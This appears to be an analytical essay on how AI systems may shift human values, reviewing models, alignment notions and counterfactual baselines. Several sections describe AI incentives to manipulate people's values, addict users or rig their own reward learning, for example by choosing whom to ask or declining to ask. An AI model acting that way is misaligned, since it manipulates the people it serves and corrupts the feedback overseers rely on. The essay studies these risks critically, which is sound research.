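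Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, total error always rises with α, which implies that the least possible influence is best. They define total error as a weighted average of the person's squared distance from E and the assistant's, with more weight on the assistant's the more people rely on it. At the default settings, introducing the assistant's influence raises total error from about 0.0036 to 0.0100.

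This conclusion depends heavily on what information the assistant has. It learns only from the user's past, so it can offer only older values, and more influence can only hold people back. If the assistant instead always had the exact value of E and pulled people towards it, the lag would be v/(α + w), or about 0.013, a third of what it was without any influence. More influence would then always reduce the lag.

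The theorem also assumes that E is the right place to go. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society sometimes changes for the worse, for example when protections for human rights erode, and that an attachment to older values could then protect people. If conditions stop changing, the lag disappears, because the assistant's model catches up with its user and stops pulling on the user's values.

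Tomašev and colleagues present slow adaptation as a form of value lock-in. In one simulation, a sudden change moves E by 1.5, and a population with strong influence (α = 0.5) is still far from it when the run ends 120 steps later. They describe this population as trapped, but they also prove that populations in their basic model always return to equilibrium eventually. By the two equations, without noise, a population with strong influence would still have about 37% of the distance to cover when the run ends, compared with 6% for one with the default influence. It would need about 350 steps after the change to get as close. This delay could be very harmful if conditions changed again in the meantime, but the population would eventually adapt, whereas in the model by Qiu and colleagues the group never recovers.

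Delay may get worse when people's values shape the conditions they live under. In an extension of the model, institutions gradually adjust to what people value, so E also moves towards V. If institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn from experience, society changes at half the pace outside forces would set alone when assistants have no influence, and at a third of that pace with the default influence. People and institutions slow each other's change, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation".

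They suggest automatically reducing an assistant's influence when its user is far from E, and making the assistant update its model faster. Both measures work in simulation, but there the assistant can measure the distance to E. A real assistant would need some other signal of what values suit the times. A forecast of future values could serve as that signal, but it could be wrong.

### When the AI pulls towards a fixed forecast

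Tomašev and colleagues do not model a forecaster, but their first equation needs only one change to describe it. Instead of tracking people's past, let the AI hold a fixed forecast F and pull people towards that:

V̇ = α(F − V) + w(E − V).

Suppose that E also stays still, at the values people would have reached without the AI. Their values settle where the two pulls balance:

V = (αF + wE)/(α + w).

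With α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the AI influences people's values twice as strongly as everything else in their lives, so their values settle two thirds of the way from E to the forecast. Suppose 40% of a population would have come to approve of a practice without the AI, and the AI forecasts 70%. Approval then settles at two thirds of 70% plus one third of 40%, which is 60%. Judged by a survey, the forecast would appear to be off by 10 points, although it was 30 points above where approval would have settled without the AI.

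An assistant that tracks users' past values would have done less damage here. With E fixed, its model would catch up with its users, and approval would settle at 40%. The forecast never catches up, so it keeps people 20 points from where they would have been for as long as the AI uses it.

Many systems would do some of both. Tomašev and colleagues consider an assistant whose model of its user is drawn partly towards a fixed set of values chosen by its developers. If a forecast of 70% approval replaced those values and influenced the assistant's model as strongly as the user's own views did, approval would settle at 55% and the assistant's model at 62.5%. The assistant would look quite responsive to its users because its model would be only 7.5 points away from their views, even though it had raised approval by 15 points.

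The size of the effect depends on the ratio of α to w, and nobody has measured either for values. The persuasion trials can't supply them because they measured the effect of brief conversations, not ongoing use of a system. If the AI's pull were only a tenth as strong as everything else, approval would settle at 42.7%, and a survey would reveal almost all of the error. The two-thirds figure illustrates what strong influence would do.

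The influence assumed here would have made one real forecast considerably more accurate. GPT-4o forecast 69% acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024, but the survey found 54.7%. If an AI with this influence had acted on the forecast, and opinion had had time to settle, the survey would have found about 64%. The error would have shrunk from 14 points to about 5, which is smaller than the language models' average error in Ghenis's broadest test.

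### What a later survey can show

If people answer honestly, a later survey can show what they think by then, but not how good the forecast was. For example, every row of the next table is consistent with an AI forecast of 70% and a survey result of 60%.

| How far the AI moved people towards its forecast | Approval without the AI | True error of the forecast | Error in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
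| Not at all | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| One third of the way | 55% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Half of the way | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Two thirds of the way | 40% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Four fifths of the way | 20% | 50 points | 10 points |

In the first row, the forecaster is fairly accurate and harmless. In the last row, it has tripled approval of the practice, and its forecast was off by 50 percentage points. A larger or better survey could not distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what would have happened without the AI, which no survey can measure.

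Large errors are easier to interpret than small ones if people move towards the forecast. Influence can then only make the forecast look more accurate, so a forecaster that misses by 20 points would have missed by at least 20 without it. But people may also react against an AI. If the forecast of 70% had driven approval down from 40% to 25%, the survey would have shown an error of 45 points, when the error without the forecast's influence was 30. A large error means that the forecast was poor or that people reacted against it, and developers would need to know which before they changed anything.

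Developers can learn more from a series of surveys than from one, but they could easily misread the results. Suppose that they update the forecast to match each new result, and that approval always settles two thirds of the way from 40% to the forecast. After the first survey shows 60% approval, they forecast 60% and the next survey shows 53.3%. They then forecast 53.3%, and the following survey shows 48.9%. Approval keeps falling towards 40% because the AI's first forecast had pushed it up, and each correction lets it fall back part of the way. Nothing outside the AI has changed, but anyone looking at the surveys would think that society was turning against the practice.

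In this case, updating undoes the damage from a mistaken forecast, so the mistake would not become permanent. If people follow the majority, though, the updates can still move everyone to one extreme.

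## Which values count when they change: present, later or both

Even if developers could measure exactly how an AI changes people's values, they would still have to choose which values to score it by. People's earlier and later values can conflict over the same action, and more data won't settle which should count. Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem that individuals face when a choice will change what they care about.

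### A decision model in which values can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. A person has a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers whatever affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's θ, with probabilities

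T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and not showing them keeps or restores his original views. The original Bob gives 10 points to every step without conspiracy theories and −100 to every step with them. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to every step without them and +100 to every step with them. Each version of Bob scores every step, including those he would live through as the other. No course of action is best by both sets of scores, so Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous".

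A change in θ may not reflect a change in values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while other people's changes looked random. An AI that always acted on the latest answer would respond to changes caused by tiredness as well as changes caused by reflection.

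### Eight ways to score the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose scores count. Let rₜ(θ) be the score that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ₀ and ends in θ_H. In every row of the table except the last, the AI chooses the policy that maximizes the formula's expected value.

| Notion | Formula | Whose values count |
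|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | Each step is scored by the values the person has at that step |
| Final values | Σₜ rₜ(θ_H) | The person's values at the end score everything |
| Initial values | Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | The person's values at the start score everything |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the AI) · rₜ(θ) | Each step is scored by the values the person would have had without the AI |
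| No influence | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ), if θ develops as it would without the AI | As moment by moment, but the AI may not alter how values develop |
| Short-sighted | rₜ(θₜ) | Present values score the present step, and the AI ignores the rest |
| Privileged values | Σₜ rₜ(θ*) | One set of values, θ*, which the designers consider correct |
| Unanimous improvement | EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ | Every set of values the person could come to have |

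In the last row, EU_θ is the expected total score under the values θ. The AI may choose only policies that score at least as well as inaction under every set of values the person could come to have. Among those, it picks one that it can't improve under some of these sets of values without making it worse under others.

Several of these notions resemble existing methods, though Carroll and colleagues warn that the matches depend on simplifications. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks is close to the first, because people click on what they want at the time. Standard RLHF for chatbots is close to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a case of privileged values.

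Whether the AI converts Bob depends on which of his values count. If each of the three steps is scored by the values he holds at that step, never showing him conspiracy theories scores 30 in total. Always showing them scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100, so the AI converts him. Conversion scores 300 by his final values but −300 by his initial values, so the AI leaves him alone if only his initial values count.

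But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, an AI that serves his initial values will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Periodically asking him for his values again may not help, because as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

They apply the notions to four other cases:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. His AI assistant can push him into it.
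- A website can show its users clickbait, which pleases them briefly and then makes them distrust the site.
- Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.
- Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI can raise his target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration.

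The next table shows what the AI does in each case. The table leaves out privileged values because what the AI does in that case depends on which values the designers pick.

| Notion | Bob | Derek | Website | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Final values | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | News | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
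| Initial values | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Raises target to three |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Raises target to three |
| No influence | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Short-sighted | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Raises target to four |
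| Unanimous improvement | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone | Raises target to three |

Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to convert Bob, push Derek, rely on clickbait or raise Charlie's target to four, though they accept that readers may disagree. By their judgments, five of the seven notions in the table permit undesirable influence in at least one case. The other two avoid it mostly by having the AI do nothing. Unanimous improvement allows influence only in Charlie's case, where Carroll and colleagues can't say whether the result is good. They conclude that every notion either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Because the five cases are invented, they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would in practice.

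Serving Derek's initial values leads the AI to change them, because they favour being a poet and becoming one changes him. Scoring by initial values removes any reward for making people easier to satisfy, but it does not stop the AI from changing people while helping them get something they now want. Derek's later self then rates every step at −10, but those ratings do not count towards the AI's score.

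Planning only one step ahead also removes some of an AI's incentives but leaves others. Clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid it. But Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI planning further ahead might have reason to addict users. They prove, for a simplified setting, that moment-by-moment scoring will reward changing people's values if the AI plans far enough ahead and the change leads to a higher long-run average score than is possible without it.

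Diana's case has the same numbers and structure as Bob's. Many people would welcome the trainer's nudge and object to Bob's conversion, but any formula that uses only those numbers must give both cases the same result. Developers could add more detail to the model, but they would first have to know which details make one change acceptable and the other not.

### How the scoring date changes the verdict

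The model can also describe a society whose shared values change. In the permit-or-ban example, an AI must choose one rule about a practice that 35% of people approve of, and its score is the share of people who agree with the rule. Suppose the AI can't change the rule once it has chosen, but can run a campaign that takes ten years to work. Approval stays at 35% for those ten years, then rises to 90% with the campaign or to 40% without it.

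| Values used for scoring | Ban and leave opinion alone | Permit and raise approval | Rule with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 65% | 35% | Ban |
| Those people would end up with without the AI | 60% | 40% | Ban |
| Those people actually end up with | 60% | 90% | Permit |
| Each year's, averaged over 15 years | 63.3% | 53.3% | Ban |
| Each year's, averaged over 30 years | 61.7% | 71.7% | Permit |

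The last two rows use the same notion of alignment and differ only in how many years the AI counts. The two options tie at exactly 20 years. A designer might choose between 15 and 30 years for technical reasons without realising that the choice decides whether the practice is legal.

Scoring by today's values keeps the ban even if people later change their minds for good reasons. The problem with unanimous improvement is that it keeps whatever rule is already in force. If the practice is banned, lifting the ban looks worse than inaction by today's values. If it is legal, banning it looks worse by the values people would have after the campaign.

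### Whether later approval justifies a change

Scoring by final values can seem fair because people who have been through a change often know more about it. On this view, the AI may bring about a change if people will approve of it once it has happened, because they will then have experienced life before and after it, and we should defer to whoever is better placed to judge.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a similar standard to government "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. They ask whether the people nudged would consider themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean what people would think if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought.

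The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that this kind of test fails for transformative experiences. An experience can be transformative because people can't know what it is like until they have it, because it changes what they care about, or both. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Tomašev and colleagues take Paul's work as a reason not to hold people to their current values, since that could keep them from experiences through which values often change. But as Pettigrew recounts, Paul and Sunstein have pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

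Pettigrew imagines someone who slightly prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he comes to love the child, and he is then very glad of the nudge. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, yet it seems wrong for a government to do this. More evidence or time to think would not change his answer, because he isn't confused or misinformed.

He also adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one. She will be glad she went ahead, but that is a poor reason to do it. The third premise fails in her case even if the first two are true.

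The second premise has another weakness when a powerful AI causes the change. Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. In the permit-or-ban example, the AI could make 90% of people content with either rule, so we can't tell from their approval which rule was better.

Education can also lead people to approve of how it changes them. Someone who learns to read music will probably be glad of the lessons, partly because the lessons taught them to enjoy it. If we ignored all approval that a change helped to produce, we couldn't count a pupil's gratitude in favour of any school. Carroll and colleagues note that influencing people is the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

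This reply is right that approval can still count when a change helped to produce it, but how much it counts depends on what else the same method could have made people approve of. Music teachers often fail to make pupils like music, and pupils who do like it can usually say what they have learned to hear. If a school could make its pupils grateful for any doctrine, their gratitude would not show whether the doctrine was good. So the comparison with teaching helps an AI only if people can resist its influence and later disagree with it, as they can with an ordinary teacher.

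Nobody chooses all their own ends, since family and society supply many of them. Many liberals therefore ask only that people endorse their ends after reflecting on how they came to have them. The nudged parent meets that standard, but Pettigrew thinks the nudge is still wrong if the parent hadn't decided how much his future values should count and would have decided in favour of staying childless. His reason is that a government, or another actor with great power over people's lives, would be shaping their ends. He compares this to a government ordering schools to teach party propaganda. A powerful AI would be such an actor, so the objection would apply to it even if each person it influenced was later grateful.

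### Weighing past, present and future selves

We might instead require people's approval both before and after a change. That protects the person who prefers to remain childless, but Pettigrew shows that it isn't enough. In a second case, the person slightly prefers to become a parent. As a parent he would value his life far less, but he would value a childless life even less, so he would approve of the change both before and after it.

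| Point of view | Remaining childless | Becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

He prefers parenthood from every point of view, so unanimous improvement and asking before and after would both allow the nudge. Yet he would be giving up a life he would keep rating at 120 for one he would come to rate at 12. Moment-by-moment scoring can avoid this mistake because it rates each life by the values he would hold while living it. Carroll and colleagues consider it a flaw that this method sometimes rejects an option that all of a person's possible selves prefer, but here that looks like an advantage.

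Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future. The value of a possible life is then a weighted average of how each self in that life rates it:

U(life) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(life).

Here uᵢ is self i's rating, and wᵢ is the weight the person choosing gives that self. Pettigrew gives the present self three times the weight of the future one. In the unhappy parent's case, parenthood is then worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining childless. In the first case, the person rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 beforehand, and rates parenthood at 128 afterwards. Parenthood is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for remaining childless. The nudge is legitimate if this kind of calculation favours it both with the weights the person would use beforehand and with those they would use afterwards.

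The person has some freedom in setting the weights. Pettigrew thinks we owe every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. We may owe more to a past self that made sacrifices for us, or to a future self that our decision will affect especially strongly. We may give less to a future self we barely recognise as ourselves. Anyone else who wants to influence us should use our weights, not their own. If we haven't set any, they need strong evidence of how we would set them.

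These requirements would restrain an AI considerably, since it would rarely have that evidence. But the weights protect less than they seem to when a later self feels strongly. In the first adoption case, parenthood wins if the future self has more than a thirtieth (about 3.3%) of the weight. If an AI could make that self rate parenthood at 1,280, a weight of about 0.3% would be enough. An AI that could create intense satisfaction could therefore justify almost any change to someone who gave their future self even a little weight.

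The method also needs a common scale for the ratings of different selves, and it isn't obvious how to find one. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the original Bob should object more strongly the longer his conversion would last. But if he is allowed to raise his ratings to prevent the conversion, Bob the conspiracy theorist can raise his in return, and neither has a reason to stop.

### When the AI affects which selves exist

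A person who weighs their future selves before adopting usually can't design those selves, but an AI with enough influence could design people's future selves. Suppose developers score the AI by a weighted average of agreement under today's values and agreement under the values people end up with. The scores in the permit-or-ban example are as follows.

| Weight on later values | Ban and leave opinion alone | Permit and raise approval to 90% | Ban and lower approval to 10% |
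|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 25% | 63.75% | 48.75% | 71.25% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

If most people already want to ban a practice, any weight on later values, however small, rewards the AI for turning more people against it. Such a campaign improves the outcome as judged by later values without worsening it as judged by today's, which also support a ban. A compromise between present and later values therefore still gives the AI an incentive to influence people, in this case by enlarging today's majority. One solution is to give weight only to the later values people would have had without the AI, which requires forecasting them.

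Pettigrew's exception for abhorrent values could also entrench present opinion, because the self who is choosing decides which values are abhorrent. A slaveholding society could have used it to give no weight to descendants who wanted abolition, on the grounds that their values attacked the moral order. But without the exception, an AI that could produce cruel later selves would have to count what those selves wanted.

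A society's later selves include people who haven't been born yet, and an AI that advises on family policy or health care affects how many of them there will be. Pettigrew's weights on a person's selves add up to one in every possible life. He considers this harmless when each life contains the same number of selves, but concedes that when the numbers differ, it may be implausible for the same reason as average utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the highest average welfare.

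Suppose two future generations would rate their society at 80 and 60, and a third, if it existed, would rate it at 65. With equal weights, the third generation lowers the average from 70 to 68.3, so an AI that maximised the average would do better if those people were never born. The sum of the ratings, by contrast, is 205 with the third generation and 140 without it. But an AI that maximised the sum would also gain from creating a generation that rated its society at 5, or from creating as many people as possible with values that were easy to satisfy.

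## Forecasting the values people would have had without the AI

An AI that serves the values people end up with can gain by changing them. Developers could remove this incentive by scoring the AI on people's undisturbed values, meaning the values they would have held without the AI's influence. In the running example, 35% of people approve of a practice today, and 40% would approve later without the AI. If the AI publishes a forecast of 50% and people respond mildly, 50% will approve. If it runs a campaign, 90% might. The target is 40% in both cases, because the world without the AI includes neither the forecast nor the campaign. Banning the practice therefore remains the AI's best option whatever it does to opinion, so it gains nothing by campaigning.

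Undisturbed values can still change over time. Here they move from 35% to 40% as society changes on its own, so the AI isn't tied to the opinions people held when it was launched. But nobody can observe these values once the AI has started to act.

### Targets an AI can learn about but not move

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a formal reason why a counterfactual target removes the incentive. They study an agent that learns its reward function while acting. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal is worth 10 points, while becoming a doctor is worth 1.

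If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Let h be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, π its policy, and P(R | h) the probability that the process gives to reward function R after that history. The process is riggable if the expected reward function,

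Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) · R,

depends on π.

An agent may give up points to steer a riggable process. If asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal, the child still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father. An agent may also refuse to learn. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent gave the two goals equal odds until it asked. It learned to go for the banker's money without asking anyone. It earned 4.9 points by its own reckoning, but −0.1 under the goal either parent would have given it. An AI that learned human values this way might avoid surveying people when it expected an inconvenient answer.

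An agent can still have a reason to manipulate its goal when the expected reward function stays constant. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" each remain the goal half the time, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

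A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. If μ stands for a possible environment, the condition is

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one only reveals what both already think.

The values people end up with are a riggable target, since the AI can help decide what they are. Armstrong and colleagues show how a counterfactual question can fix this. Suppose an agent has to pursue whatever goal is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now, and it can write the note itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that the note would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own note is pointless, because doing so gives it no information about that goal. The same method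 works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal that the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy.

But the choice of default can decide the goal. In the simulations, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct even when the father disagreed. Designers would also have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs.

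They class the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong proposed in 2017, as a version of the same idea. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. A random mechanism sometimes hides its answer from everyone, and the oracle is scored only at those times, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer. In the running example it would answer 40%, even though publishing that figure would raise approval to 46% under the mild response.

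This is one of the few versions that researchers could check. If they hide the oracle's answer, a later survey measures the outcome the oracle was asked to predict. But hiding an answer removes only that answer's effect. The oracle's earlier answers and other AI systems would still influence people. A forecast for 2060 would also have to stay hidden until 2060.

### Baselines for recommender systems

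The most detailed attempts to estimate undisturbed preferences concern recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes a recommender causes with "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if users could see and take in everything on offer and fully controlled how their tastes developed. No such users exist, so the paper approximates these shifts with the ones that occur under a recommender that picks items at random.

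They measure how far a recommender departs from this baseline by

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · nₜ].

Here xₜ describes the item a user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's actual preferences, and nₜ is the preferences they would have had under the baseline. The first product is how much the user values the item, and the second is how much they would have valued it. D is large if the recommender has led people to love items they would otherwise have disliked.

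Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. They trained one recommender only to maximise engagement over time, and another to serve the users' actual, initial and natural preferences equally well.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, as the recommender leaves them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

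The second recommender got about 30% less engagement than the first but scored far higher by both the preferences users started with and those they would have developed naturally. The researchers calculated these scores from the true preferences of simulated users. Developers of a real system would have to estimate preferences from behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the first recommender's score by natural preferences was 2.05 instead of −1.09. Their model still ranked the two recommenders correctly overall, but it wrongly predicted that users would naturally have liked the first one's recommendations.

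A random recommender isn't neutral either. The simulated users' tastes also drifted under it, in the opposite direction from the drift caused by the engagement-trained recommender. Random recommendations are a tolerable stand-in for having no video feed, but random medical or political advice would not be an acceptable baseline for an AI that advises a whole society.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to harm it deliberately. People's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective gives an AI credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The score for an action a is

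U(a, Z_ā),

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is the condition the delicate part would have been in had the AI taken the default. An AI that ran clinics would get credit for treating patients better, but not for persuading them to expect less.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and scores 10 points. With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path. Likewise, an AI with this objective wouldn't campaign to change opinion but would adapt if opinion changed for other reasons.

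The estimate of Z_ā doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the AI does. Suppose developers wrongly estimate that 55% of people would have approved of a practice without the AI, when 60% would have wanted it banned. The AI would permit the practice, but it would gain nothing by campaigning. The incentive could return if the developers tried to correct their mistake using later surveys, because the AI can influence those surveys.

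They would also have to decide when the baseline starts. In the general form of the method that Farquhar and colleagues describe, each new decision starts a new baseline from people's current values. Suppose approval would have stayed at 40% without the AI, but the AI's ordinary work raises it by one percentage point a year as a side effect, and the change lasts. After twenty years, approval is 60%. A baseline that started at launch still gives 40%, which ignores what most people now want, while one that restarts every year gives 60%, including the 20 points the AI added.

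Side effects like this can occur even without an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where it slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. So the method is safe only where accidental influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might qualify, since they already withstand pressure from competing sides. This argument would be weaker if one AI advised most of the public.

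### Removing AI from a society's history

Removing a powerful AI from thirty years of history would change society much more than switching off one user's recommender for a week, which leaves everyone else almost unaffected. There are several ways to imagine those thirty years without the AI.

A world without the AI could be one where humanity decided not to build such systems. But a society that made that decision would probably be more cautious than ours, so its values would differ for that reason as well as because it had no AI. It could also be a world where only this AI is missing and others still operate. If five companies each removed only their own system from their forecasts, each would count the influence of the other four as part of the natural course of events.

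A third possibility is that the AI exists but avoids influencing anyone's values, though it is unclear what this would mean for a system that people use. Chess programs have changed how people play chess and what they think of it, even though nobody designed them to change attitudes. People and a widely used AI form a single system, and there may be no unique way to determine what one would have done without the other.

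The choice of baseline matters because different baselines could give conflicting answers. Suppose that 30% of people would have approved of the practice in a society that refused to build AI, and 55% in one that lacked only this system. The AI should ban the practice under the first baseline and permit it under the second, and developers couldn't determine which baseline to use by collecting more data about the actual world.

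In their 2024 comparison of alignment notions, Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is difficult to define in practice. They argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where defining inaction is especially difficult. This advice is sensible but doesn't supply a target.

Over several decades, the two societies would come to contain different people, because an AI that affects where people live and whom they meet also affects who is born. The AI would be serving the undisturbed values of some people who were never born. Some of the people it governed would have no undisturbed values, because they would not have existed without the AI.

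### Snapshots and averages

Developers could avoid these problems by using people's values just before advanced AI arrived. Surveys and other records from that time exist, so this target is much easier to check than an imagined history. It gives 35% in the running example, and nothing the AI does afterwards can change it.

The main trouble with a snapshot is that people haven't formed views on choices they have never faced. If parents could one day edit their children's personalities, surveys from the 2020s would contain some first reactions to the idea but nothing from people who had lived with the results. An AI would have to extend the old values to the new case, and the snapshot wouldn't determine how. This problem would get worse as technology advanced.

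A long average is more flexible. An AI might serve the average of people's values over the past fifty years, so that no sudden change could move the target much. But this only delays the AI's influence. Suppose approval has been 35% for decades and the AI quickly raises it to 90%. The fifty-year average passes 50% after about fourteen years and reaches 90% after fifty. A two-hundred-year average would pass 50% after about 55 years. An AI that planned far enough ahead would still gain from raising approval, and people who changed their minds for good reasons would have to wait just as long for the AI to act on their new values.

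### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) defines the AI's target by idealised conditions instead of a particular date. Its first example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is to have box B. For humanity as a whole, the target is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI acts on these wishes where they agree.

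This is a forecast of values under conditions that will never occur. Yudkowsky names three things that could make it unreliable. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. This kind of muddle resembles a self-defeating forecast.

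By 2004, Yudkowsky had also recognised that the AI's own influence was a problem. The system would look ahead for threats to things people will value, but its output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He left open how to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion, writing that he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem".

Yudkowsky saw a related difficulty in the programmers' choice of a starting definition. Different reasonable definitions might all lead to the same final one, or they might lead to several, each justified by its own standard. The second case is like having several forecasts that would each come true. He suggested that the system could check whether one of the alternatives is obviously best, but the standard for that comparison would also come from a starting definition.

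In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that if the design worked, humanity's extrapolated volition would itself decide what the AI's code should be, and might replace the AI with something else. He rejected the picture of an independent AI trying to satisfy an external target. On this view, people's extrapolated selves would have chosen any influence on their values. But this doesn't settle whose volition the system extrapolates. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, refers to "currently existing humans". The AI could change the target if it repeated the extrapolation with people it had already influenced, but not if the phrase means people as they were when the AI was launched.

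The forecast also depends on whether the extrapolated people grow up in a society that contains the AI. If they do, the recursion returns, because the AI again influences the values it is supposed to follow. If they don't, the forecast has to describe a society without AI, and it is hard to say what that society would be like.

Even with a perfect definition, the forecast might be impossible to compute. Culture seems to be chaotic, in that small differences can grow into large ones. If an error of 0.1 percentage points in measuring present opinion doubled every five years, it would reach 1.6 points after twenty years and 25.6 after forty. Halving the initial error would extend the useful range of the forecast by only five years. If the imagined society contains advanced AI, the forecaster must also predict the discoveries of systems about as capable as itself, and it can't generally do that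 faster than those systems could make them. Leaving AI out of the imagined society avoids this problem, but small measurement errors could still grow.

Forecasters might still predict the range of values a society is likely to hold, much as climate can be easier to predict than weather. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open where it can't predict humanity's course. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if the extrapolation became too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. These are good precautions, but an AI that followed them might get very few instructions from a forecast a century ahead.

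### A limit on harm and its cost

The commenter on *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* who disputed that AI tends to make people predictable also defended using natural preference shifts as a baseline, an idea that came partly from the commenter's own work. The commenter argued that if developers judge an AI by the values people would have had without it, the AI won't drive people into states of mind that are bad by those values. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but it keeps the AI's effects from being arbitrarily bad.

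Scoring an AI by the values people would have had without it is a fair defence against the worst cases, because the AI then has no reason to make everyone love something they would have hated. But the protection depends on the forecast being accurate, and the values it forecasts can be as mistaken as people's present ones.

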